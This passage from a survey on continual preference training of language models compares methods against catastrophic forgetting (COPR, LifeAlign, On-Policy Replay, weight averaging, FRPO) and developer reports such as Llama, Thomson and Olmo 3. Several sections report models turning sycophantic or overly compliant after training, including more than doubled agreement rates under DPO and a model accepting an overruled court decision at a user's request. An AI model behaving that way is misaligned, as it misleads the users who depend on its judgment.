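The intractable $Z(x)$ cancels because only ratios matter. The score $A$ rises in even steps from the worst answer to the best. With two answers, the rejected one scores $-a$ and the chosen one $+a$, where $a$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that averages one third. Suppose the previous model favours the rejected answer by 60 to 40. With $a = 1/3$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the target multiplies the chosen answer's odds by 3.8, which makes them 72 to 28 in its favour. Once the model reaches that ratio, this part of the loss stops changing the model.

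Training then goes as follows:

1. On the new examples, minimise the average squared difference between $\log P_\theta$ and $\log P^*_t$, and add an SFT loss on the best answer.
2. Save a small share of the examples together with their target probabilities.
3. In later updates, compute the same squared difference $D_i$ on the examples saved from each earlier task $i$, and require that it stay at or below its value $d_i$ at the start of the update.
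4. Raise the weight $\lambda_i$ of that requirement while the model violates it, and lower it otherwise.

The loss in a later update is therefore

$$\frac{J_{\text{new}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(D_i - d_i)}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to optimise one quantity while keeping others within limits. Each update measures $d_i$ afresh, so if one update ends slightly over its limit, the next begins with a looser one. The constraint also covers only relative probabilities. Two answers can keep a ratio of 72 to 28 whether together they make up 1% of the model's output or a billionth, so an old chosen answer can still become rare. Zhang and colleagues add the SFT loss to counter this problem for new examples, but the constraint on old examples has no such term.

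They tested COPR on Llama-7B with three tasks in a row: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Preference models scored the answers between 0 and 1. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) is an older method that slows changes to the weights most important for earlier tasks. These are the scores after the last task, with the average of the three:

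| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT in sequence | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.708 | −0.043 |
| SFT with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Online RL, retrained on all data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | – |

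COPR performs nearly as well as retraining on everything, but its advantage over DPO with replay has little to do with forgetting. Just after the model learned the first two tasks, its scores on them averaged 0.847 with COPR and 0.826 with DPO with replay (calculated by subtracting backward transfer from the final scores). That gap accounts for about four fifths of COPR's final lead on those tasks. The remaining 0.005 is about the size of the variation between runs. The main results do not include DPO without replay, so they cannot be used to determine how much forgetting either method prevented.

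The preprint, *COPR* (2024), reversed the ranking, with a backward transfer of −0.029 for COPR and the same −0.024 for DPO. The published version draws the size of the score at random and measures distance by squared differences instead of KL divergence. These differences may explain the change, but a ranking that flips with such details is fragile. In the preprint, forgetting also depended heavily on task order. Backward transfer was −0.049 when summaries came first and questions second, but −0.006 when reviews came first and questions last. Cutting the saved share from 5% to 1% lowered the average score by only a point but worsened backward transfer from −0.029 to −0.041.

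The evidence for the constraint itself is better. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the average fell to 0.712 and backward transfer to −0.056. Replacing it with ordinary replay gave 0.752 and −0.025, and fixing its weight gave 0.759 and −0.028. COPR also preserved variety, with 66% of the two-word sequences in its answers distinct, compared with 69% in human answers and 42% in answers from DPO with replay. The method needs neither a reward model nor new samples during training, and it saves only a few numbers with each old example.

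CPPO is an earlier method from much of the same team, built on PPO. It adjusts how much each sampled answer contributes to training. It also has to keep its reward model up to date, and when doing so it penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Zhang and colleagues call this reward model a bottleneck when the tasks differ, and say CPPO does better when the task stays the same and only the subject changes.

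### Replaying old pairs and filtering the update

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, keep DPO's pairwise comparison but weaken its push on pairs the model has already learned. With $m$ for the reward margin, their focalised loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m).$$

Differentiating both losses gives the strength of the push at different margins:

| Reward margin | DPO | Focalised loss |
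|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

At a margin of 3, a pair has almost no further effect on the model. Li and colleagues describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO's on pairs the model has yet to learn, but at a margin of zero its effect is about 40% weaker than DPO's. Every pair starts at zero if the reference is the starting model. The choice of reference also determines whether the loss can distinguish old pairs from new ones. If the reference is a model from before any of the updates, old pairs start with positive margins and have little effect. If it is last month's model, old and new pairs all start at zero, so the loss treats them alike.

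The model trains on new preference pairs mixed with old ones from a buffer of fixed size. After each task, 20% of the new pairs are added to the buffer, and the oldest are removed if the buffer is full. Over a long series of updates, the earliest pairs would be removed first, and for many assistants those include examples of refusals.

A second component, memory consolidation, edits the change in the LoRA adapter before adding it to the model:

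1. Break the change into independent components by singular value decomposition, and keep the largest ones that together account for 90% of its squared size. Li and colleagues treat the rest as noise.
2. Compare what is left with the saved changes from earlier updates, and split it into a part that lies along their directions and a part at right angles to them.
3. Halve the part along the old directions, keep the other part whole, and add the result to the weights.

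In two dimensions, if earlier updates all lay along the horizontal axis, LifeAlign would turn a new change of $(3, 4)$ into $(1.5, 4)$ and a change of $(-3, 4)$ into $(-1.5, 4)$. It halves the overlap whether the new change would reinforce the old update or reverse it, so "conflict", the paper's word for the overlap, is too strong. Bhandari and colleagues found that the adapter's movement in the second stage was almost at right angles to the adapter from the first stage. If that were also true of LifeAlign's updates, the method's second and third steps would change them very little.

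Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with six datasets in sequence, covering general instructions, human-written answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. A judge model scored the answers out of ten, and the scores appear here as percentages:

| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 44.5 | −9.2 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
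| CPPO | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| Plain replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Separate model for each dataset | 54.8 | – |
| Joint training | 57.0 | – |

The paper's summary gives sequential training an average of 39.7, but the six task scores for sequential training average 44.5. LifeAlign matched joint training and was the only method in the comparison with positive backward transfer. Replay alone scored 49.1. Adding the focalised loss raised that to 51.8 and adding memory consolidation raised it to 55.6, so consolidation contributed more. The ablation does not separate the effect of removing small components from that of halving the overlap, but performance peaked when the overlap was halved, which suggests that halving it has some effect.

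LifeAlign's lead over plain replay shrank from 8.3 points on Qwen to 3.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 on Mistral-7B. The sequential baseline is also harsher than repeated DPO because each task began with three passes of SFT at a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage. SFT probably caused much of the forgetting. The result also does not show strong safety. On the first harmlessness dataset, LifeAlign scored 54.4, below EWC's 61.8, under a rubric that gives a plain refusal of a harmful request 8 out of 10.

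Besides the buffer, LifeAlign must store one adapter-sized change for every past update. This is a modest amount of storage for a company, and the extra calculations happen only once per update.

### Replaying old prompts with the model's own answers

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reuses old prompts but replaces their saved answers, which go out of date sooner. If a model still solves a problem but now words its solution differently, training on the saved answer pushes it back towards the old wording. Before each update, the current model therefore answers each old prompt once. A scorer ranks the answers, and the best are combined with the new data for the next round of supervised fine-tuning.

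The smallest replay budget tested adds 50 replayed examples, split equally among the earlier tasks, to 5,000 new ones. One version of the method scores answers by the task's own measure, such as correctness. The other doesn't need known correct answers. It scores answers by the model's average log-probability per token, so it keeps those the model is most confident in.

The main test ran three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters through the eight tasks of TRACE, including stance classification, meeting summaries and code completion. The table shows backward transfer in percentage points with 1% replay:

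| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT in sequence | −13.9 | −10.9 | −17.1 |
| Replay of saved answers | −4.3 | −3.4 | −5.4 |
| Self-distillation | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| On-Policy Replay, task score | −2.3 | −2.0 | −2.9 |
| On-Policy Replay, confidence | −2.1 | −1.8 | −2.7 |

Replaying the saved answers to 1% of each earlier task's examples removed about two thirds of the forgetting, and using fresh answers nearly halved what remained. Self-distillation caused the least forgetting, but pulling the model towards its teacher also limited new learning. On Qwen2.5, it scored 27.8 for meeting summaries, compared with 63.8 for On-Policy Replay.

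The gains in final accuracy are less certain. Chen and colleagues report that On-Policy Replay with task scores beat ordinary replay by 2.9, 2.2 and 3.6 points on the three models, but averaging the eight task scores in the same table gives leads of only 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points. At a replay budget of 10%, the reported average was 65.9 for On-Policy Replay and 66.1 for ordinary replay, although On-Policy Replay's fresh answers still led to less forgetting.

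One experiment replaced the best of the model's answers with the worst. At a 10% budget, backward transfer worsened from −0.65 to −3.47, while ordinary replay gave −1.37. From this, Chen and colleagues credit on-policy sampling in the abstract but the filter in the body of the paper. The experiment supports crediting the filter, because both sets of answers were on-policy and differed only in quality. Answer quality is also a problem for the confidence filter, which lets through fluent mistakes. On one set of arithmetic problems, the version using it scored 59.6, below ordinary replay's 65.0.

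There is also a proof that replaying likely answers keeps forgetting low, but it is weaker than it looks. It assumes that forgetting is at most a constant times the KL divergence from the previous model on old prompts. For a small change of size $\delta$, KL divergence shrinks with $\delta^2$, but the loss on an old task generally changes in proportion to $\delta$, so the assumption can hold only if the model was already at its best on that task. The proof also limits only the effect of the replayed examples, not the effect of the new data, which causes the forgetting.

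All of this work concerns SFT, but a developer could adapt the idea to preference updates by having the current version answer old prompts about poisons, keeping the good refusals, and adding an SFT loss on them to DPO. This would avoid the pairs of near-identical refusals that lowered refusal rates in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, because no refusal would be used as the rejected response. The method would need a dependable filter, because if the current version already refuses too rarely, training on its unfiltered answers would reinforce the fault.

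### Averaging the weights before and after an update

The simplest way to keep part of an old model is to average its weights with those of the new one:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

If a weight goes from 0.20 to 0.60 during an update and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the averaged model uses 0.30. Averaging thus keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the update, as the first step of grafting does.

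Averaging can do better than split the difference. Suppose the loss on old abilities is a bowl with its lowest point at the old weights, and the loss on new preferences is a bowl with its lowest point at the new ones. The averaged model then suffers a fraction $\alpha^2$ of the full harm and gets a fraction $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the full gain:

| $\alpha$ | Share of the gain | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
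| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |

Real loss surfaces are not perfect bowls, so these numbers only illustrate why the method can work. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, first posted in 2023, tested weight averaging in actual preference training. The alignment tax, meaning the loss of earlier abilities, grew as training pushed the reward higher. Averaging the weights from before and after training gave a better compromise between reward and retained abilities than the other methods tested. Because the tax grows with reward, comparisons between methods are fair only at equal reward.

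That work covered a single round of preference training. Over several rounds, the result depends on which old model goes into the average. Always averaging with the previous version keeps a share $\alpha$ of each update's change, while always averaging with the original model also shrinks earlier updates every round. In the second case, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the first update keeps half of its change after its own round, a quarter after the next and about a thousandth after ten rounds. Averaging with the original protects what the original model learned, but it would itself erase preferences learned since.

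OFS-DPO, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains two LoRA adapters, one fast and one slow, and links them with an extra term in the loss. When preferences come from several domains, an extended version combines the fast adapters from each domain as a weighted sum. This requires a second adapter during training and a saved adapter for each domain. The weights determine how much the combined model retains from each domain.

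Averaging takes almost no computation. Evaluation takes much more, because the developer has to test several values of $\alpha$ on both old and new behaviour.

### Preparing a model for later updates

Every method so far requires whoever runs the later update to cooperate. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, want the model to keep its behaviour under ordinary fine-tuning too. Their method, FRPO, asks during the first round of training how low the reward could fall if someone later changed the model by a limited amount:

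$$\max_{\pi}\;\left\{\min_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $Q$ is any later version of it, and $\rho$ limits the KL divergence between them, averaged over prompts. Searching through every possible $Q$ would be hopeless, but the worst one has a known form. It multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales, so bad answers become more common. The minimum can then be replaced by

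$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

where developers choose $\lambda$ directly instead of $\rho$. Large values bring back the ordinary average reward. Small ones give more weight to the worst answers.

For example, suppose one model earns a reward of 0.9 on every answer, and another earns 1 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth. Their average rewards are equal, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the formula gives 0.90 for the steady model and 0.75 for the erratic one. In the worst case for the erratic model, a later change of only 0.41 nats would raise its share of bad answers from 10% to 45%. Reweighting the steady model's answers could not lower its average reward, because they all earn 0.9.

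Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how far real fine-tuning moves a model. They trained Mistral and four Qwen2.5 models, of 3 to 32 billion parameters, for safety with GRPO. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for one or two passes, at various learning rates, with and without LoRA. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence grew, and larger models lost less. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, the point at which helpfulness nearly collapsed, so the researchers used that as the main limit in their tests. This limit is generous, since it allows 60 nats over a 200-token answer.

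In the reported tests, models trained with FRPO kept substantially more of their safety behaviour than models trained with GRPO after later SFT or RL on other tasks, including mathematics and instruction following. In another test, models learned mathematics first and then programming, and the FRPO model's final accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 22% higher than the GRPO model's. This suggests that FRPO can preserve other abilities as well as refusals.

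FRPO modifies GRPO without adding computation and needs no old data during the later update. But it requires online RL and a reward for the behaviour worth protecting, so it can't be applied directly to DPO. Its limit on KL divergence is also an average over prompts, so a later update that changed the model on only 1% of prompts could reach 100 times the limit on those prompts. The tests contain two stages, and a developer would presumably have to repeat the robust training at each update to keep the protection.

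### Test conditions and deployment

The tests come closer to a deployed assistant in some respects than in others:

| Method | Stages in sequence | What later updates train with | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPR | 3 | Its own preference loss | Some old examples and their target probabilities |
| LifeAlign | 6 | SFT, then a variant of DPO | Some old examples and every past adapter change |
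| On-Policy Replay | 8 | SFT | Old prompts, and usually a way to check answers |
| FRPO | 2 | SFT or RL | Nothing |

None of these four comparisons includes the most useful baseline for this purpose, plain DPO on successive batches. Apart from the tests of FRPO, they mostly use models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, while the results of Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less. An assistant updated monthly would also go through more stages in a year than any of the tests include.

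COPR requires knowing which examples belong to which earlier task, and LifeAlign edits the weights at the end of each task. A company could supply these task boundaries by treating every release as a task. But a release combines many changes in behavior, and some deliberately reverse earlier ones. If version 8 should answer ordinary questions about paracetamol, stored examples of version 7's refusals will work against the change. The developer has to remove outdated examples first, and there is no easy way to remove their effects from past adapter changes or averaged weights.

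Most developers can keep their preference pairs, subject to privacy rules and users' deletion requests, and retrain on all of them at each update, so they may not need these methods. Over ten equal batches, this means training on 55 batches' worth of pairs in total, compared with 10 for plain sequential updates and about 12 if each update also replays 5% of every earlier batch. Preference datasets are so much smaller than pre-training datasets that even 55 batches may be affordable. Training on all the data together (joint training) was at or near the top in both COPR's and LifeAlign's tests, and Wolf and colleagues found restarting from an earlier model more reliable than continuing from the latest one. The specialised methods make most sense for a developer who has lost access to old data or updates the model very often.

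A separate group, Li and colleagues, tested a version of CPPO, and it scored below plain replay on all three models. This was not quite a replication, because they trained every baseline with SFT and DPO, whereas CPPO was designed for online RL. Several groups have also tested EWC, which led to less forgetting than COPR in one paper and more than sequential training in another.

Plain replay has the most consistent support. It reduced forgetting in the LifeAlign and On-Policy Replay experiments, which used different tasks and kinds of training, and Meta used a form of it for Llama 2. LifeAlign has not yet been used in a deployed model, and Li and colleagues list a trial in a live system as future work.

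## Developers' reports of repeated preference rounds before release

Developers usually put a model through several rounds of preference training before they release it, and some publish accounts of what changed between rounds. The newsletter Interconnects counts five rounds for Meta's Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron. According to the newsletter, developers train in rounds because annotation companies deliver preference data in batches, and because a series of small training runs shows early on whether a model is developing as planned. Developers' accounts often cover much larger models than the experiments described so far, but they rarely include the comparisons needed to identify what caused any forgetting.

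### Llama 2 and samples from earlier versions

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model, V1 to V5. Meta made the early ones by rejection sampling. In each round, the latest model answered each prompt several times, a reward model selected the best answer, and Meta trained the next version on the selected answers using SFT rather than DPO.

Up to V3, each version's training samples all came from the version before it. The model improved overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme. Meta's researchers noticed this through qualitative analysis of its answers rather than from a benchmark score. For later versions, they added the best samples from all the earlier ones. They say this brought considerable improvement and dealt with the lost abilities, but they give no figures. They also collected new preference data and improved the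 reward models between versions, so the improvement may have other causes. A controlled test would have required training V4 twice, with and without the older samples.

The rhyming skill probably faded from the training data rather than being forgotten in the strict sense. According to a remark about sampling settings in the same paper, every new version started again from the base model. Suppose V1 rhymes in 60% of the poems that call for it, and the reward model slightly favors unrhymed lines, so that each round of selection halves the odds of a rhyme. V2 would then rhyme 43% of the time and V3 27%, while the reward scores kept rising. Bringing back V1's answers would help in such a case, but protecting old weights would not. Although those answers were off-policy by then, they may have preserved rhyming that the newest samples had lost.

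Meta could also check for regressions without extra annotation, because annotators in each round compared answers from the new version and the previous one on fresh prompts. An overall comparison can still miss a narrow loss. If poems make up 1% of prompts, a new version that loses every comparison on poems, instead of half of them, lowers its overall win rate by only half a percentage point. Meta chose among candidates within a round mainly by its latest reward models' scores, which would not reveal a loss that those reward models do not penalize.

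### Llama 3 and the loss of long-context ability

For Llama 3, Meta repeated a loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. A team member quoted in Interconnects said that this simple loop worked best and let people working on coding or mathematics add data to it independently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several choices that bear on forgetting. The DPO stage relied mainly on recent pairs from the best models available, which kept the data close to the policy being trained. Meta added an SFT term on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, which counters the fall in their probability. It also averaged the weights of models from different training experiments. Interconnects describes such changes to the loss and the averaging as marginal gains compared with better data.

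The clearest account of a loss concerns long documents. Late in pre-training, Meta increased the amount of text Llama 3 could handle at once from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only short examples then caused significant regressions in this ability. Having people annotate such long texts was impractical, so Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write questions, answers and summaries about them. Performance on short and long tasks was best balanced when these examples made up 0.1% of the SFT data.

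Meta then ran DPO on short examples alone and saw no harm to long-context performance, as long as the model still handled long contexts well after SFT. Its researchers suspect that DPO did less damage because it took fewer training steps. If so, a longer DPO run might have lost the ability too. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, so readers can't tell how large the first loss was or how small a loss the researchers would have noticed.

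### Thomson's route from Qwen

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a case closer to updating a finished assistant. Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news information, took two open Qwen models that already followed instructions and changed all their weights. The larger has 397 billion parameters and the smaller 35 billion. The work had three parts:

1. Value realignment changed how the model answers politically contested questions. It combined a direct edit of the weights with one pass of DPO, and produced a model called Snowdon.
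2. Continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens added professional knowledge. The team then averaged the result with the weights from before this step, to recover general abilities.
3. Preference training and online RL turned that knowledge into useful behaviour. The large model went through two stages of DPO and two of RL, and the small one skipped the second DPO stage. The result was Thomson.

Chen and colleagues put DPO before RL to save computation. RL is the most direct way to teach behaviour, but preference pairs from other sources can specify simple things, such as the model's name or the format of an answer, with far less computation. By their figures, the two DPO stages used about 1.2% of the large model's training computation, and RL used 44%.

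They left out a separate SFT stage because they found that it quickly damaged general abilities, even with a broad dataset that included replay. They say DPO was much more robust. They give no SFT scores at that point but cite *CapTrack*, which also found that DPO did less damage. Thede and Winzeck worked on both projects, so the two findings are not fully independent.

SFT did not disappear altogether, because the DPO loss contains an SFT term. For a prompt from dataset $c$, the loss on a pair is

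$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar h(x,y_c)-\bar h(x,y_r)\big]\Big)+\alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_c), \qquad \bar h(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Dividing by the number of tokens $|y|$ changes the scale of the DPO margin, so values of $\beta$ from the ordinary and averaged versions are not comparable. Suppose a chosen answer of 100 tokens gains 0.05 nats per token and a rejected answer of 300 tokens loses 0.02 nats per token. The ordinary margin is $\beta \times 11$, while the averaged margin is $\beta \times 0.07$.

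The weight $\alpha_c$ is large for datasets with strict facts or formats, where the model should imitate the chosen answer closely. It is small or zero for style, helpfulness and the refusal of malicious requests, because many different answers may be equally good. This reasoning is reasonable, but the small weight leaves refusals with the least protection against the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found.

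### Where Thomson's pairs came from

Some of the data in the first DPO stage was rehearsal data, meant to restore abilities that realignment and continued pre-training had weakened. The prompts covered mathematics, science, safety, instructions and several languages. A group of open models answered each prompt, and a judge model ranked the answers. The top answer became the chosen one. The rejected one was the answer from the model being trained if that answer ranked third or lower, and otherwise the runner-up.

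Chen and colleagues describe using the model's own answers as a way to keep examples on-policy. However, only the rejected answers are on-policy, because the chosen ones still come from another model. Pan and colleagues showed that training on such pairs can act much like SFT on the chosen answers.

In another kind of preference pair, more of the chosen answers are close to the model's own writing. The team took a professional document and generated a question that the document answers. The model in training reasoned about the question without seeing the document, while a critic model that could see it gave one hint at a time, such as a missing point or a mistake to correct. The model then wrote the final answer from its own reasoning. Such an answer can contain knowledge the model would not have reached alone, in wording close to its own. A judge with access to the document selected answers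 for the pairs from among these, answers from other models, and the model's own unaided answers.

The second DPO stage trained the large model to carry out long research tasks. Each pair contrasted two ways to continue from the same point in a recorded task. In one group, the rejected continuation was an answer from memory, often with invented sources, and the chosen one was a search tool call. These continuations came from other models. To limit the damage to what the model had just learned, the team used a lower learning rate than before, a larger $\beta$ and a single pass over the data. The stage took 67 training steps, compared with 382 in the first.

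### Choosing the mixture

The team trained models on many mixtures of datasets to decide how much of each dataset to include in the first stage, and used the results to predict which mixtures to try next. They ranked mixtures by the geometric mean of their test scores, which a weak result lowers more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same ordinary average as two scores of 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.3 instead of 0.5.

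Most of the early trials used a small model to save computation. But the best mixture for the small model would have done worse on the large model than one the team had chosen by hand, so the team continued the search on the large model. The final mixture raised the geometric mean from 0.20 for the hand-chosen mixture to 0.70. These scores are standardised, so the rise does not mean 50 percentage points. The final mixture also had the highest ordinary average, including on tests the search had not used. A mixture that suits one model may likewise not suit its successor, and the report contains no rule for deciding when a developer needs to search again.

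The first DPO stage raised scores for multilingual performance by 9.1%, reasoning by 5.1%, and safety and values by 4.5%, but lowered coding by 2.9% and writing by 3.3%. Some of the gains may be abilities that had been lost earlier, since rehearsal was meant to restore them. The finished large model scored higher on writing than the original Qwen, so comparing only those two versions would not reveal the drop during DPO.

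The team also checked whether DPO had left the answers varied enough for RL. They measured the expected best reward among $k$ answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the expected reward is 0.45 for one answer and 0.60 for the better of two. A model that always earned 0.5 would score higher at $k=1$ but lower at $k=2$. The model did better after DPO at every $k$ they tried. This is good evidence that DPO did not leave the model with a single kind of answer on those tasks, but the tasks were chosen for the coming RL training, so the result is little evidence of variety on other tasks.

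### Where Thomson's losses arose

The scores of the original model, Snowdon and Thomson help to locate the losses. All figures are percentages for the large model:

| Test | Qwen | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual tasks | 77.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
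| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |

Three of the four points lost in coding were lost by Snowdon, before the main DPO stages began. The loss of the fourth is doubtful. The coding score is the mean of two tests, one on repairing real software and one on working in a computer terminal. Thomson scored 33.2 and 48.3 on these, which average 40.8, but the table gives 39.9. The averages for Qwen, Snowdon and all three small models match the table. If Thomson's separate scores are right, almost none of the coding loss came after Snowdon. The terminal test has only 89 tasks, so the drop from 54.0 to 48.3 is about five tasks. But the small model's coding score also fell, from 39.8 to 35.6 after realignment, before rising to 37.4, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

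Robustness fell much further and then mostly recovered. One of its two tests checks whether a model notices that a legal question lacks necessary facts, and the other checks whether it refuses a user's instruction to rely on an overruled court decision. Scores on the missing-facts test changed little between Qwen and Snowdon. If robustness is a plain average of the two tests, the score on overruled decisions must have fallen from about 81 to 33 and then risen to 63. The model had become far more willing to do what the user wanted, even when it was wrong to do so, and the later training only partly corrected this.

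Realignment included a weight edit and DPO, and the published scores do not separate their effects. Either could have weakened the model's resistance. The edit removed a direction that separates the model's internal states on sensitive and neutral questions. For the DPO data, a judge had discarded synthetic answers that refused or avoided the question, so training on the remaining examples favored engaging with the question. The later recovery also has several possible causes. The DPO data included safety examples, and the RL stage rewarded safe answers and resistance to hostile instructions.

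Chen and colleagues had tested Snowdon before continuing. On their selected measures, general ability stayed within a point of the original and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. But on a wider suite of 11,167 adversarial prompts, the large model's pass rate fell from 93.6% to 78.8% with step-by-step reasoning switched off, as in the earlier tests. The automated judge that scored this suite had not been checked against human ratings, but it scored all the models on the same prompts, so the contrast is hard to dismiss. The small model's pass rate fell only from 89.2% to 87.7% with reasoning on, so a trial on that model would not have revealed the large model's decline.

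The 22-point gain in the long-context row is unlikely to come from an edit to political values. The small model scored 73.8 both before and after realignment, so the large Qwen model's 53.0 may reflect a problem with the test run. If so, the real improvement from Qwen to Thomson is much smaller than it appears.

### Other releases

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, provides some of the evidence for running DPO before RL. Its preference pairs contrast answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with much weaker ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on these pairs improved the model when further imitation of the stronger model's answers helped little. The developers then gave both the SFT model and the DPO model 1,000 steps of RL. The SFT model caught up on some tests but never finished ahead. This comparison isolates the DPO stage better than most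 release reports do, but it covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and a subset of the usual tests.

The same preference dataset at first harmed another model. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the plain DPO recipe ran normally but left benchmark accuracy below that of the SFT checkpoint. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Two mechanisms spread the tokens evenly among the experts during training. The developers had set these mechanisms for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages and kept them on during DPO, so the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens. When the developers switched both mechanisms off, it changed for only 5%, and they report that DPO then improved the answers while preserving reasoning. Much of the damage probably came from these mechanisms rather than from the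 preference pairs or the DPO loss, so adding replay might not have addressed the cause.

Hugging Face used a variant of DPO on its small open model SmolLM3. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), an outside reader's notes on the project, reports a gain of 15 to 20 points over SFT on tests of instruction following such as IFEval. But the preference-trained model did worse on long documents than the base model. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes how the developers restored this ability. They averaged the weights of several preference-trained models and merged the result with an earlier checkpoint, in a ratio of nine to one. The merged model matched the base model's score on a long-context test with texts of up to 128,000 tokens. This alone doesn't show that preference training caused the loss, because the merge undid a little of every training stage after the earlier checkpoint.

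### Losses that developers may not report

Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, so outside studies can find losses that release reports do not emphasise. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophantic agreement, or unwarranted agreement with users, across the training stages of Olmo 3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RL. DPO also improved the model's performance on reasoning tasks and made it a better starting point for RL.

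Olmo's DPO data held 125,000 pairs that contrast the large Qwen model's answers with the small one's, and another 125,000 ranked by a GPT judge. Training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the large-and-small pairs alone. One plausible reason is that the large model's answers are consistently more agreeable, so training on these pairs reinforces agreeableness even when their subject is unrelated to it. This can happen whenever the two sides of a pair come from different sources, and here both sources were off-policy.

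A developer's standard tests can also miss problems. The SmolLM3 team was chatting informally with its model when it found that a bug had removed users' custom instructions from the training samples. The team's usual metrics had not revealed the bug, much as Meta's had not revealed the rhymes. Published accounts probably include only some of these discoveries, since a company has little reason to describe a failed candidate that it fixed or abandoned.

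Developers also judge their own models in ways that may favour those models. Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 compared the answers than when Meta's own reward models did. Thomson Reuters had 35 attorney editors compare Thomson with rival systems without knowing which was which, and the editors preferred Thomson overall. But Thomson had legal research tools that its rivals lacked. The editors also did not compare Thomson with the Qwen model it came from, so their preferences are weak evidence about what the model lost through the updates.

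Better evidence would require developers to repeat parts of the training with one thing changed. Repeating both of Thomson's DPO stages on different pairs would add only about 1% to the computation for the final run. To learn whether the difference remained at release, the company would also have to repeat the RL stages, which took about 38 times as much computation as DPO. A less computationally demanding step would be to run the same tests after every stage and publish all the scores, including those for refusals and for abilities that no stage was meant to improve.

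## Evidence from models updated while people were using them

After a release, a developer can also measure how people respond to each new version. The fullest public record of such measurements comes from Meta's chat characters, which users can create themselves. Using an update process they call CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the underlying model, V1 to V15, between January 2024 and spring 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and eight went to users afterwards.

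### How Meta updated its chat characters

Each cycle went roughly as follows:

1. Sample recent conversations, filter them for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicates, and cap any one character at 3% of the sample.
2. Ask trained annotators which of two replies is more engaging, and train reward models on all the pairs collected so far.
3. Have a pool of models, including larger ones that Meta did not deploy, answer prompts from recent traffic. Keep the answers the reward model scores highest.
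4. Run SFT on Llama 3.1 70B with those answers, safety data, examples that correct known faults, and data from Llama 3.1's own post-training.
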